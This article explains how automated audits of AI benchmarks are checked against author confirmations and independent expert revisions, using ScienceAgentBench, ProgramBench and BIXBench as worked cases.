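# Checking automated benchmark audits: confirmation by the benchmark's authors and revision by independent experts

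## What an automated benchmark audit is and how its findings are checked

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a set of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use benchmarks to compare models, and regulators have begun to rely on them too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) notes that under the EU AI Act, benchmarks will help determine which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk. Most benchmarks pair each input with a desired output, called the reference answer (also the gold or ground-truth answer).

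Some of these tasks are faulty. The reference answer may be wrong, or the scoring program may reject a good solution, in which case the score partly reflects the fault. In an automated benchmark audit, a language model or a statistical procedure searches for such faults. The audit produces a list of findings, each naming one supposed fault in one task. A defect is a real fault, whether or not any audit has reported it.

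Researchers have used two human standards to decide which of an audit's findings are defects. In author confirmation, the people who built or maintain the benchmark review the reported findings and say which ones they accept. An expert revision set consists of corrections made separately by domain experts who did not build the benchmark. Researchers treat these corrections as known defects and count how many the audit also found. Papers tend to present either standard as "validation", although the two measure different things.

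### The parts of a task and what goes wrong in them

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a task into four parts: the instruction the model receives, the reference answer (in this paper, a program), the script or model judge that scores the output, and the software environment everything runs in. This division is intended for tasks where a model writes and runs code. A multiple-choice question has the first three parts and almost no environment. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists processor, memory and time limits separately, but counts defects in those limits as environment defects.

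An instruction is defective when it leaves out something the scoring depends on, contradicts itself or requires something impossible. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, give the example of a prompt to "sort the records" whose test accepts only descending order by a secondary key that the prompt never names. A competent reader could follow that prompt and still write a program that fails the test.

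A reference answer can be wrong in its logic, its handling of the data or its format. The benchmark then marks correct solutions as wrong and gives credit to models that repeat the author's mistake.

Scoring defects are often trivial. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) describes a benchmark whose grader rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00" when the correct answer was "$5". OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a defect in a set of 500 programming problems drawn from real software repositories. The tests for one problem import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a programmer who fixes the bug with a differently named function fails at the import.

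The environment is defective when it blocks a valid solution, for example when the prompt requires inspecting the project's history with `git log` but the machine doesn't have git. A task that worked at release can also break a few months later because a software package or public website it depends on has changed.

Often each part of a task looks fine by itself, and the defect is a mismatch between two of them. In `query-optimize`, a task in the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, the test required the database file to stay identical byte for byte, but the instruction did not include this requirement. Buchanan and colleagues repaired the instruction. They could presumably have relaxed the test instead, so whether this was an "instruction defect" or a "scoring defect" is partly a convention. (When an issue could be a fault in either the instruction or the reference answer, the protocol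 of Tu and colleagues assigns it to the instruction by default.) Category labels are therefore a poor guide when researchers compare a finding with a known defect. A better criterion is the root-cause match, meaning that the finding describes the same underlying fault as the known defect, so that one repair would fix both.

In most of the examples so far, benchmarks mark right answers wrong. Passing wrong answers is at least as serious an error, and harder to notice, since nobody complains about a pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions for a sound task. A model should be able to solve the task if and only if it has the ability in question (task validity), and the scoring should report success if and only if the model has succeeded (outcome validity). τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, failed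 the first condition. It contains deliberately impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and it counted an empty response to them as a success. An agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

Audits differ on whether graders are more often too lenient or too strict. *Veritas* (2026) ran candidate answers through the official graders of six benchmarks and found both kinds of error, but mostly leniency. In DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, 36 of 106 audited tasks gave full marks to the reference solution with one piece removed. OpenAI reported mainly excessive strictness in SWE-bench Verified, where 35.5% of the tasks it audited had tests that enforce unstated implementation details, and another 18.8% had tests for functions the description never asked for. But OpenAI had picked 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve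 consistently. Problems with lenient tests are seldom among those a model fails, so the selection probably explains much of the difference.

These faults can change model rankings substantially. In one comparison that Stanford HAI cites, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place after researchers revised the benchmark.

### Why models run the audits and people still judge them

Careful human review takes a lot of work and still misses faults. To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. It later audited 138 of those 500, with at least six engineers on each problem, and found material faults in 59.4% of them. Tu and colleagues offer an explanation they call solution fixation, in which someone who already knows the intended solution does not notice what is missing from the instruction. More rounds of review by people who know the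 solution may not help much.

Models are also now good and cheap enough to read every part of every task side by side. Tu and colleagues audited 50 bioinformatics tasks with five models for under $15. Wang and colleagues audited 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and flagged 25.7% of the tasks as having at least one major issue.

That last number is the share of tasks flagged. Wang and colleagues checked 56 of the major findings by hand and found that 73% were fully correct and 91% were at least partly correct. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* attaches a confidence score to each finding but warns that the scores are not calibrated. In formal mathematics, *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) similarly reports that models catch most errors in computer-checkable problem statements but that people have to filter out the false alarms.

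A second model cannot replace the human judge. Buchanan and colleagues gave two coding assistants from different companies the same rubric and the same 89 tasks. On the main defect category, the assistants reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, on which 1 is perfect). The researchers note that "agreement measures consistency rather than correctness"; two models with the same misconception will agree on it. Execution gives stronger evidence, because if a grader passes a plainly broken program, running the program shows the grader's mistake. But someone still has to establish that the program is broken, and this is exactly what is disputed when the instruction leaves a requirement vague.

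### Four measures

Two standard measures describe how good an audit is.

- **Precision** = findings that are real defects ÷ all findings
- **Recall** = real defects that the audit found ÷ all real defects

An audit with low precision wastes reviewers' time, and one with low recall leaves faults in the benchmark. Diagnostic tests in medicine have the same two problems, though recall is called sensitivity there. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), the reporting standard for studies of such tests, also distinguishes two terms that AI papers treat as the same. A reference standard, which is all that benchmark auditing has, is the best available way of establishing the truth, while a gold standard would be free of error.

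The denominator of recall is the difficulty, since nobody holds a list of all real defects. Wang and colleagues observe that the experts who could write such a list are typically the people who wrote the benchmark, and that the defects of interest are the ones they may have overlooked. Researchers therefore substitute a list that they do have, and this produces two further measures, both of which Tu and colleagues define:

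- **Known-issue recovery** = defects on the known list that the audit found ÷ all defects on the list
- **Finding alignment** = findings that match a defect on the list ÷ all findings

Recovery is only a proxy for recall, and alignment is only a proxy for precision. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* states that alignment is "not true precision". The figures also depend on what counts as a match. A strict count accepts only root-cause matches, while a loose one also accepts findings that point to the right area of the task. Tu and colleagues calculate alignment only over findings in tasks that contain a known defect, which leaves out any false alarms in other tasks. Alignment also counts findings, while recovery counts defects, so if an audit correctly describes one defect twice, both findings count toward alignment but the defect counts only once toward recovery. Wang and colleagues measured between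 1.0 and 1.64 matching findings per recovered defect, depending on the audit and the benchmark.

### One audit under both standards

In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks, 20 have one defect each. An audit flags 16 tasks, 12 of them correctly. Its true precision is 12/16, or 75%, and its true recall is 12/20, or 60%.

Suppose first that the benchmark's authors receive the 16 flagged tasks and judge all of them correctly. They accept 12 and reject 4, which gives the true precision. The 8 defects the audit missed are among the other 84 tasks, which the authors had no reason to examine.

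Now suppose that outside experts had already corrected 10 of the 20 defective tasks, and that the audit caught 6 of those 10. Recovery is 6/10. Only 6 of the audit's 16 findings match the experts' corrections, so alignment is 6/16. Each of the other 10 findings lowers alignment equally, although 6 are real defects and 4 are false alarms.

| Measure | True value | From the authors' verdicts on 16 flags | From the experts' 10 corrections |
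|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 12/16 = 75% | 12/16 = 75% | 6/16 = 37.5% (finding alignment) |
| Recall | 12/20 = 60% | no estimate | 6/10 = 60% (known-issue recovery) |

The 60% in the last cell equals the true recall only because the example assumes that the experts' 10 defects are typical of all 20. The audit missed 8 of the 20, so it could have caught anywhere from 2 to all 10 of the defects on a list of 10. Its recovery could therefore be anything from 20% to 100% while its true recall stayed at 60%. A list full of faults that take specialist knowledge to see will make an audit that is good at spotting mismatches between files look worse than it is, and a list of obvious slips will make it look better.

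If every item on the list is a real defect, alignment calculated over all findings cannot exceed precision, and the gap between them is the share of findings that are real but unlisted. In *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026), the first answer key for the auditing tasks left out a real defect, and an auditor that reported it was penalized for a false positive. One remedy is to check the unmatched findings. *GUITAR-Bench* (2026), which plants defects in apps and has models look for them, samples 20 unmatched reports per model and checks whether they describe faults that were already in the original app.

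People who review only what a machine has flagged can't catch the flaws it missed, whether they are a benchmark's authors or independent experts. In the audit behind OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Five engineers then reviewed each flagged task, and this review identified 249 as broken. OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the benchmark is broken is a share of all 731 tasks, so it in effect treats the 445 unreviewed tasks as sound, though some may be broken. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports two different model-based audits of the same 731 tasks. The audit that studied failed attempts flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the audit comparing instructions with tests had not flagged.

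*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) faced the same problem in checking a model's medical claims. Its audit covered only flagged claims, so a clinician also reviewed 100 claims that the system had accepted, without seeing the system's verdicts. Assessing the errors a system fails to flag requires a sample like this or a statistical correction.

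### Independent of what?

Papers on benchmark audits often call a check independent without saying what it is independent of. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* uses the word both for ScienceAgentBench's authors, who confirmed twelve defects the audit had reported to them, and for experts who had revised another benchmark without any contact with the audit. The word has three separate senses here.

A reviewer can be independent of the benchmark's authors. The authors know what they meant, which helps in disputes about intent but makes it harder for them to notice omissions. Admitting a defect also puts their reputation at risk, so an admission is good evidence, while their rejection of a finding deserves somewhat less weight.

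It also matters whether the people checking an audit's findings are independent of the people who built it, since the builders would like its precision to be high. Wang and colleagues therefore rank repairs that maintainers made for their own reasons, without seeing the audit, as their strongest evidence. They give a lower rank to lists that researchers curated to test audits and to their own internal check of the findings, which produced the 73%.

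The last sense is independence from the audit's output, meaning that reviewers made up their minds before seeing the findings. *STARD 2015* requires medical studies to report whether the people who assessed the reference standard had access to the test's results. The concern is automation bias, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides into errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss problems the aid did not flag. Asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation reduces over-reliance. OpenAI did this with SWE-Bench Pro, where its engineers judged each task from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution before opening the automated analysis. This guards against errors of commission but not errors of omission, because the engineers received only tasks that had already been flagged.

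The corrections used to check an audit can also depend on the audit itself. Buchanan and colleagues compared their audit with the repairs in a later release of Terminal-Bench, but the audit had helped to produce those repairs, so they describe the result as retrospective agreement. An audit can also depend on the published corrections if the auditing model finds them online, so Buchanan and colleagues turned off web search for the test.

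Author confirmation normally has only the second kind of independence. A revision set that outside experts finished before the audit began can have all three kinds and still be only half complete. In the invented example, the audit's apparent precision would be 37.5% even if rigorously blinded experts had made the ten corrections.

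## ScienceAgentBench: twelve defects confirmed by the benchmark's authors

ScienceAgentBench tests whether a language model can write the programs that scientists use to analyze data. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ScienceAgentBench*, took its 102 tasks from 44 peer-reviewed publications in bioinformatics, computational chemistry, geographical information science, and psychology and cognitive neuroscience. The model under test receives an instruction and a description of the data, and has to write a complete Python program. A scoring script then checks the program's output against a criterion specific to the task, such as a minimum accuracy on held-out data. (Where the output is a figure, GPT-4o compares it with the reference figure.)

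In 2026 Tu and colleagues audited ScienceAgentBench with their system, BenchGuard, and the benchmark's authors agreed that twelve tasks had defects. The benchmark's authors later published a repaired version, so readers can compare what the audit reported for each of the twelve tasks with what the authors changed.

### What the first reviewers saw

Nine graduate students wrote the tasks by adapting published code. They started with 110 and dropped four that ran too long or were hard to set up. Nine subject experts, including senior PhD students and professors, then reviewed the other 106. The experts judged whether each task was realistic and whether the instruction described the reference program accurately and in the language of the field. They also corrected the rubric for manually grading programs. In response, Chen and colleagues rewrote 41 instructions and removed three tasks. Finally,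 the graduate students checked one another's tasks and ran the reference programs to reproduce the results. The team then refined 29 more tasks and discarded one.

This is more review than most benchmarks get, but it had two gaps. First, Chen and colleagues list the instruction, the data description, the reference program and the rubric as what they showed the experts, but not the scoring script, so the experts were poorly placed to notice a script that contradicted the instruction. Second, running a reference program tests only the program, because it opens the files named in its own code whether or not the instruction names the same ones.

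### How BenchGuard audits a task

BenchGuard puts all the parts of a task into a single call to a language model, and some simple rule-based checks run alongside. The prompt takes the model through six phases:

1. Work out from the instruction what output the task requires.
2. Trace the reference program line by line and compare its method, files, columns and output format with the instruction.
3. Trace the scoring script and check that it measures what the instruction requires and accepts every valid output.
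4. Look for missing, contradictory or impossible requirements in the instruction.
5. Look for missing packages, wrong paths and insufficient resources in the environment.
6. Merge duplicates and write the final list of findings.

Phase 4 filters out trivial complaints. The auditor should not flag an instruction for omitting column names, because a model under test can find them by opening the data file. A missing significance threshold does count as a fault, because the model cannot learn from any file which threshold the author intended.

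In phase 6, the auditor merges two findings if a single repair would resolve both (the one-fix test) and splits a finding in two if one of its concerns could be fixed without the other (the split test). Without these rules, an auditor could inflate the number of findings by describing the same defect in several ways, or hide a wrong finding by combining it with a correct one.

Each finding gets one of fourteen subcategories:

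| Part of the task | Subcategories |
|---|---|
| Reference answer | wrong logic or method; wrong handling of data; wrong output format |
| Scoring | bias toward one implementation; mismatch with the instruction; valid output formats not covered; wrong tolerance; random variation not allowed for |
| Instruction | missing requirements; contradictions; impossible as written |
| Environment | missing or conflicting packages; wrong paths; too little time or no access to a needed service |

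Tu and colleagues refined these categories while auditing ScienceAgentBench and the bioinformatics benchmark BIXBench, the same two benchmarks they use to evaluate the system. They expect other fields, such as web navigation, to need further subcategories.

The auditing model also rates each finding's severity on four levels, from low to critical, where critical means that the task is impossible or fundamentally broken. It then estimates the probability that the defect is real. BenchGuard labels findings at 0.8 or above "Confirmed", those from 0.55 to 0.79 "Likely" and those from 0.3 to 0.54 "Possible", and it suppresses the rest. "Confirmed" is an unfortunate label because it reflects only the model's confidence, and no author or expert need have seen the finding.

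In an optional mode, the auditor also sees a program that an AI agent wrote for the task, along with its score and the scoring log. The prompt includes a warning not to assume that the agent was right. The program is an example of how a reader might understand the instruction. If a reasonable program fails because it lists its results in a different order from the reference, the auditor has a concrete reason to suspect the scoring.

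### Two of the twelve defects

The instruction for task 29 named a different input file from the one packaged with the task. An auditor following the six phases could find this mismatch three times, as a difference between the program and the instruction, a contradiction in the instruction, and a wrong path in the environment. Correcting one file name removes all three, so they count as one finding under the one-fix test. BenchGuard files it under the instruction and rates it critical. All five auditing models identified it when given an agent's program. The critical rating may be too high, because ScienceAgentBench gives models a listing of the data folder, and a capable model might guess which file the author meant.

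Task 12's instruction required drugs to be given in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule's structure as a line of text (ethanol is `CCO`), but the scoring script checked for drug names. A model that followed the instruction therefore failed even if it chose the right drugs. This is probably the task of finding existing antiviral drugs that might work against COVID. Its published success criterion is that the model's top five drugs match the reference top five, and it doesn't specify how to write them.

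Tu and colleagues suggested repairing task 12 by making the script accept SMILES or by making the instruction ask for names. Either change would remove the contradiction, but only the first would also mark earlier answers correct if they had followed the original instruction. The benchmark's authors chose the second, which leaves those answers marked wrong.

### Finding the twelve again

Tu and colleagues ran BenchGuard with five models and counted how many of the twelve defects each model found. The recovery figures below count only root-cause matches. The alignment figures also include partial matches and cover only findings on the twelve defective tasks.

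| Auditing model | Recovery, task files only | Recovery, with an agent's program | Alignment, task files only | Alignment, with an agent's program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 7/12 (58.3%) | 8/12 (66.7%) | 41.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7/12 (58.3%) | 7/12 (58.3%) | 57.9% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7/12 (58.3%) | 10/12 (83.3%) | 47.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10/12 (83.3%) | 11/12 (91.7%) | 58.1% | 67.6% |
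| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7/12 (58.3%) | 10/12 (83.3%) | 51.9% | 59.0% |
| All five together | 11/12 (91.7%) | 12/12 (100%) | – | – |

All five models together cost $22.72 for the 102 tasks, or $27.57 with the agents' programs.

The 100% combined recall is close to guaranteed because the twelve defects came from the same auditing process, so the list could not include a defect that BenchGuard missed. The five models' true combined recall is 100% if ScienceAgentBench contains only these twelve defects and 25% if it contains 48, but the table would look the same either way.

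The list of defects depends on which models ran the audit. Opus 4.6 was the only model that found the defect in Task 78, a contamination of the test data, when agents' programs were available. If Tu and colleagues had not used Opus and the defect had stayed off the list as a result, Sonnet's recovery would have risen from 10/12 to 10/11. The four remaining models together would still have reached 100%, even though their audit had missed a defect.

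The comparison between models shows how repeatable the findings are. Given only the task files, most models miss in a single run about five of the twelve defects that the process as a whole can find. A later test, in which two coding assistants applied BenchGuard's procedure to the task files, also shows how repeatable the findings are. Claude Code recovered ten of the twelve defects and OpenAI's Codex recovered seven.

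Tu and colleagues later changed how they described these numbers. The first version of the paper, from April 2026, called the twelve defects the "ground truth" for "measuring recall" and reported recall and precision in its results table, though it mentioned that further defects might exist. The revision of October 2026 calls the twelve a "confirmed-discovery set" and renames recall as known-issue recovery and precision as finding alignment. The headline figures stayed the same. The new names are right, and the researchers have withdrawn the claim of 100% recall for which the first version might be cited.

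### How many findings did the authors reject?

BenchGuard's precision can't be calculated from the verdicts of the benchmark's authors, because neither version of the paper reports how many findings they received or how many they rejected. Tu and colleagues write that the benchmark's authors confirmed all twelve defects, but the twelve include only confirmed defects, so this would be true however many findings were rejected.

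On the twelve defective tasks alone, the five models produced 145 findings when given only the task files and 194 when also given the agents' programs. Many of these repeat one another across models, but somebody still had to decide which were worth sending to the benchmark's authors. A precision calculated on the findings sent would therefore reflect that person's judgment as well as BenchGuard's performance. The table excludes findings on the other 90 tasks.

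Even twelve acceptances out of twelve would leave considerable uncertainty about the audit's accuracy. An audit whose findings are right 78% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of producing that result.

Of the 194 findings made on the twelve tasks with agents' programs, 77 matched none of the confirmed defects. In the revised paper, Tu and colleagues sorted these 77 and classed 36, the largest group, as generic complaints about scoring that showed no harm to a score. In others, the models disputed a defensible scientific choice or asked for information that the task already supplied. But 16 identified concrete contradictions between parts of a task. These 16 describe three possible further defects, in tasks 29, 32 and 78, which the researchers do not count as confirmed. The alignment figures in the table may therefore count some correct findings against the models, and the benchmark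 authors' list of defects may be incomplete even for tasks they examined and repaired.

### What the authors changed

The repaired benchmark, ScienceAgentBench-Verified, appeared as part of a project to build training tasks for scientific programming. In *D3-Gym*, Moussa, Li and colleagues (2026) report fixing nine unclear instructions, two erroneous reference programs and one redundant reference result. Their team includes Ziru Chen and Huan Sun, the first and last authors on the original benchmark paper, so the team knew what the tasks were for.

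A published repair is better evidence than a reply to an email. The authors had to find something to change, and anyone can inspect the change. It also shows where they thought the fault was. BenchGuard's list has seven instruction defects, four reference-answer defects and one scoring defect. The totals differ from the authors' by only two or so, but the task-by-task comparison shows more disagreement than that:

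| Task | Defect as BenchGuard's list describes it | Part that BenchGuard blamed | Part that the authors changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Pearson's *r* versus *R*² | Reference answer | **Instruction** (the requested statistic) |
| 12 | SMILES versus drug names | Scoring | **Instruction** (now asks for names) |
| 21 | Wrong deforestation rate | Reference answer | Reference program or result |
| 26 | Singular versus plural naming | Instruction | Instruction |
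| 29 | Wrong input file | Instruction | Instruction (input file name) |
| 31 | Unspecified analysis method | Instruction | Instruction |
| 32 | Wrong analysis grouping | Instruction | **Reference program or result** |
| 34 | Infeasible requirement | Instruction | Instruction (input file name) |
| 35 | Unspecified output format | Instruction | Instruction (input file name) |
| 67 | Wrong path for saving output | Instruction | Instruction (output schema) |
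| 78 | Test data contamination | Reference answer | Reference program or result |
| 92 | Column dimension mismatch | Reference answer | **Instruction** (matrix factor definitions) |

The two lists contain the same twelve tasks. In eight, the authors changed the part that BenchGuard had flagged, and in the other four (9, 12, 32 and 92) they changed a different part.

Task 9 involves Pearson's *r*, which measures how closely two variables follow a straight line, and the related statistic *R*², usually the share of variance that a model explains. BenchGuard blamed the reference program, despite its rule of assigning doubtful cases to the instruction. The authors changed the statistic that the instruction asks for, so by their account the program was correct. In task 92, BenchGuard also blamed the program and the authors changed the instruction. In task 32, BenchGuard blamed the instruction,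 possibly because of its rule for doubtful cases, but the authors changed the reference program or its stored result.

These disagreements hardly affect the count of root-cause matches, because in each case the audit had found two parts of a task that were inconsistent with each other, and one repair made them consistent. But they matter to anyone who wants to apply an audit's suggested repairs automatically. Tu and colleagues recommend human approval because many of the repairs change which answers count as correct.

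Where the authors made a repair is also imperfect evidence of what they thought was wrong. Rewriting an instruction takes less work than correcting a program, running it again and replacing its stored output. Some of the nine instructions may have been repaired only because they were easier to change than the programs they didn't match.

Among the eight agreements, task 35 is doubtful. BenchGuard's list gives its defect as an unspecified output format, but Moussa and colleagues include it among the tasks whose input file names they corrected. The two accounts of task 67 differ less, with one describing a wrong save path and the other an unclear output schema. For task 34 they are compatible, since the "infeasible requirement" could easily be a file that does not exist. The descriptions are only a few words long, and one instruction can contain two faults, so differing accounts may both be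 right. Still, authors who confirm that a task is broken have not necessarily confirmed the reason the audit gave. A record of author confirmation should therefore state what the authors agreed to for each finding.

The repair also provides little evidence about defects beyond the twelve. Moussa and colleagues write that they checked and fixed the issues BenchGuard flagged. They report no repairs to the other 90 tasks, which suggests that they did not search those tasks for defects themselves. They also thank Xinming Tu, the BenchGuard paper's first author, for contacting them and helping to construct the repaired version, so the people who judged the findings were not fully separate from those who built the audit.

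### Small score changes in both directions

If a defect blocks valid solutions, repairing it should raise scores. Moussa and colleagues first tested several agents on the repaired benchmark in an unchanged software environment. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working in a loop where it debugs its own program, went from solving 36 of the 102 tasks (35.3%) to 39 (38.2%). The coding assistant Claude Code went from 45 tasks to 46, and Codex from 44 to 46. Adding the corrected reference programs and results then changed the scores by at most about one task.

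Some scores fell. A version of the small open model Qwen3-8B, trained on a larger model's successful solutions, dropped from 14.7% to 13.7% with three attempts per task, a loss of one task. Tu and colleagues cite a different fall, from 43.1% to 41.2% for a Qwen3-8B trained on its own solutions, and interpret it as the removal of undeserved credit. That interpretation is doubtful because the figure is the share of tasks where at least one of three programs ran without errors and saved its output in the right place, whether or not the output was correct, so the model may just have written two more programs that crashed.

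Part of the rise for untrained models seems to come from dividing by fewer tasks. Qwen3-32B went from 19.6% to 20.0% with three attempts per task. On 102 tasks, 20 successes give 19.6% and 21 give 20.6%, so a score of 20.0% is impossible, but it fits 20 successes on 100 tasks. Similarly, untrained Qwen3-8B's rise from 11.8% to 13.8% fits a change from 12 of 102 to 13 of 94. Tu and colleagues list this as a gain of two percentage points, but it seems to reflect one more solved task and a shorter benchmark. The results for Claude and Codex are better evidence because they do fit 102 tasks.

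In those results, repairing twelve tasks changed the number solved by one to three. Repeated runs of the same agent could plausibly differ by that much. Most of the confirmed defects either did not stop these agents from solving the task or occurred in tasks the agents also fail for other reasons. The authors' confirmation shows that the defects are real, but their effect on scores has to be measured separately.

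### What authors overlook and what only they know

Tu and colleagues attribute the missed defects to solution fixation, a term they base on Jansson and Smith's (1991) research on design fixation, the tendency of designers to stay close to an example they have already seen. They connect it with the curse of knowledge, which Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) described as the difficulty people have in predicting the judgments of others who lack their knowledge. A task's author has one working program in mind, and the choices in it feel obvious, so the author leaves them out of the instruction and writes a scoring script that accepts only the results those choices produce.

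The experts who originally reviewed ScienceAgentBench may also have had this problem, because they could see the reference program while judging whether the instruction described it accurately. A reader who can resolve every ambiguity by checking the program will notice fewer of them. A better test would be to give the expert only what the model receives, ask for a solution, and see whether it passes.

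Fixation is an interpretation, though, and nobody has tested it on these twelve defects. Some have simpler explanations. A wrong file name is a slip, and it went unnoticed because the reference program does not use the instruction. The experts apparently did not see the scoring script, which is enough to explain the SMILES mismatch.

The same habits of mind could affect authors when they judge an audit's findings. An author who thinks a choice is obvious may reject a correct finding as pedantic. Chen and colleagues could also defend an unspecified method as intentional, because they kept ScienceAgentBench's instructions short so that models would have to make scientific decisions without detailed directions. That defense holds only if the scoring script accepts results from every reasonable method. In task 31, the authors accepted the complaint that the analysis method was unspecified and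 revised the instruction. How often they used the defense for other tasks is unknown, since the rejections are unpublished.

There are also findings that only the authors can settle. To catch programs that recite memorized code, Chen and colleagues removed five random data points from the test set of each task where this was possible. For tasks that involve training a model, they split the data again and replaced the test labels with dummy values such as −1. An outside auditor who compares the files with the original publication will find missing rows and meaningless labels, and could reasonably report both as data defects, but the authors know that both are deliberate. Similarly, only they can say which statistic task 9 was meant to use, because the files show only that the two parts disagree.

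Some of the authors' reasons for a rejection therefore deserve more weight than others. They can support a claim about the data's history, such as "We removed those rows to prevent cheating", with the code that removed the rows. But "Any expert would know to do it this way" is a claim about other people, which experts outside the project are better placed to judge.

### ProgramBench and the missing replies

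Author confirmation also requires the authors to respond. Tu and colleagues had Codex apply BenchGuard's procedure to ProgramBench, a benchmark in which models reconstruct existing programs without access to the original code. The audit covered 200 tasks and produced 114 findings in 45 of them. It rated 26 findings, in ten tasks, as high-severity bugs and the other 88 as medium-severity warnings. By type, 88 findings concerned the environment or configuration and 23 command-line flags.

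Tu and colleagues sent what they call representative findings to the maintainers. The maintainers confirmed some and were still reviewing the others when the paper was published. Tu and colleagues do not state how many findings they sent or how many the maintainers confirmed.

If the maintainers have confirmed *c* findings, rejected *r* and left *p* pending, the precision of the findings sent is between *c*/(*c* + *r* + *p*) and (*c* + *p*)/(*c* + *r* + *p*). Suppose they received 20 findings and have so far confirmed 8 and rejected none. The precision is then between 40% and 100%. Leaving out the pending findings gives 8/8, or 100%, which is probably too high because maintainers can confirm an obvious bug in minutes and will put off the findings that need an argument. Counting every pending finding as wrong gives 40%, which would rise over the following months as the maintainers confirmed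 more findings, even though the audit hadn't changed. If the maintainers have moved on to other work and don't respond, this rule would give even a perfect audit a precision of zero.

The findings may not be independent. If many of the 88 environment findings come from one setting that the tasks share, a single decision by the maintainers could settle dozens of them and sharply raise or lower the apparent precision. A fairer count would group findings by cause before sending them, then report how many were sent, accepted, rejected and unanswered as of a given date. Tu and colleagues describe the 114 findings as preliminary and do not count them as confirmed defects.

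## BIXBench: an audit compared with revisions by outside experts

The list of twelve ScienceAgentBench defects came from BenchGuard's own audit. For BIXBench, Tu and colleagues could use a list made before their audit.

BIXBench is a set of 205 bioinformatics questions that the research organization FutureHouse and its collaborators published in 2025. Each question comes with a folder of research data, which the model being tested must analyze to give a short answer, such as a number or a gene name. The reference answer comes from a notebook containing the original analysis code and its results. Several questions can share one folder. For example, bix-52-q2 and bix-52-q7 are about the same data.

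### How Phylo revised the benchmark

Phylo makes Biomni Lab, an AI agent for biologists. In February 2026 the company tested four agents on all of BIXBench, and Biomni Lab did best, answering 52.2% of the questions correctly. That seemed low to Phylo because its users found the agents helpful in daily work, so its staff examined the wrong answers. Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026) attributes some of them to real gaps in the agents' biology, such as confusing genes that become more active with genes that become less active. Others came from ambiguous questions, such as one that asked about "benign" genetic variants without saying whether "likely benign" ones counted. In other cases the reference answer was wrong, for example because the notebook used a different file from the one named in the question.

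Phylo then sampled questions from the benchmark and looked for problems, removing some questions and rewording or correcting others. The resulting set, BixBench-Verified-50, has 50 questions, 17 of them revised. Several domain experts helped review whether the reference answer was correct, whether the question gave enough context and whether it was clear what kind of answer was expected. Phylo also tried "not to overcorrect" and left questions loosely worded where it thought a competent expert could fill in a missing detail.

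Phylo did not report how many questions it removed. It presumably removed those it could not easily repair, so any later comparison with the 17 revisions leaves out what may have been the worst defects. Because of the removals, the share of remaining questions that were revised, 17 out of 50 (34%), is also not BIXBench's defect rate. For instance, if Phylo had sampled 60 questions and removed 10 as faulty, the defect rate in its sample would have been 27 out of 60 (45%).

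### Turning 17 revisions into 24 issues

A revised question could have more than one fault, so Tu and colleagues used BenchGuard's split test to divide the 17 revisions into 24 issues. Twelve questions have one issue each, three have two and two have three. One question with three issues, bix-31-q2, lacked instructions for correcting for differences between laboratory batches. Its reference answer also omitted that correction and wrongly counted FAM138A as a protein-coding gene.

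Of the 24 issues, 21 concern incomplete instructions and three concern reference answers. These totals depend partly on how Tu and colleagues classified the revisions. Phylo changed the reference answer in four of the 17 questions, but two of those changes count only as instruction issues. For example, bix-27-q5 did not specify how many components to keep in a principal component analysis, a method for reducing many variables to a few. Phylo revised both the question and the answer, but Tu and colleagues counted this as one instruction issue.

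Tu and colleagues classified none of the 24 as a scoring or environment defect. They count bix-54-q7's failure to name the software for the analysis as a gap in the instruction. Phylo's description of its review does not mention the scoring code, so the absence of scoring issues is weak evidence that the scoring is sound. If an audit correctly reports a scoring defect, the list will probably contain no matching issue.

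Tu and colleagues compared the audit with the list by pairing each issue with each finding about the same question. A language model, the alignment judge, labeled each pair "aligned" (the same root cause), "partial" (the right area but not the exact fault) or "unrelated".

For example, question bix-22-q4 asked for the correlation between gene length and average expression in protein-coding genes, but the reference program first dropped every gene with fewer than ten reads in total. A finding that the instruction omits this filter is aligned with the experts' revision. A finding that the instruction is vague about which data to use would probably be partial, and a complaint about rounding would be unrelated.

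### What the audit found

BenchGuard audited the 50 original questions with the same five models as before, but this time it did not give them any agent's attempt at the task. Each recovery figure below is out of 24. The counts of matching findings include partial matches and are calculated from the percentages that Tu and colleagues published.

| Auditing model | Exact recovery | Exact or partial | Matching findings, 17 revised questions | Matching findings, all 50 questions | Cost |
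|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 11 | 23 | 35 of 42 | 35 of 114 | $0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 14 | 13 of 17 | 13 of 43 | $2.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 21 | 24 of 43 | 24 of 102 | $1.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 19 | 21 of 31 | 21 of 66 | $5.98 |
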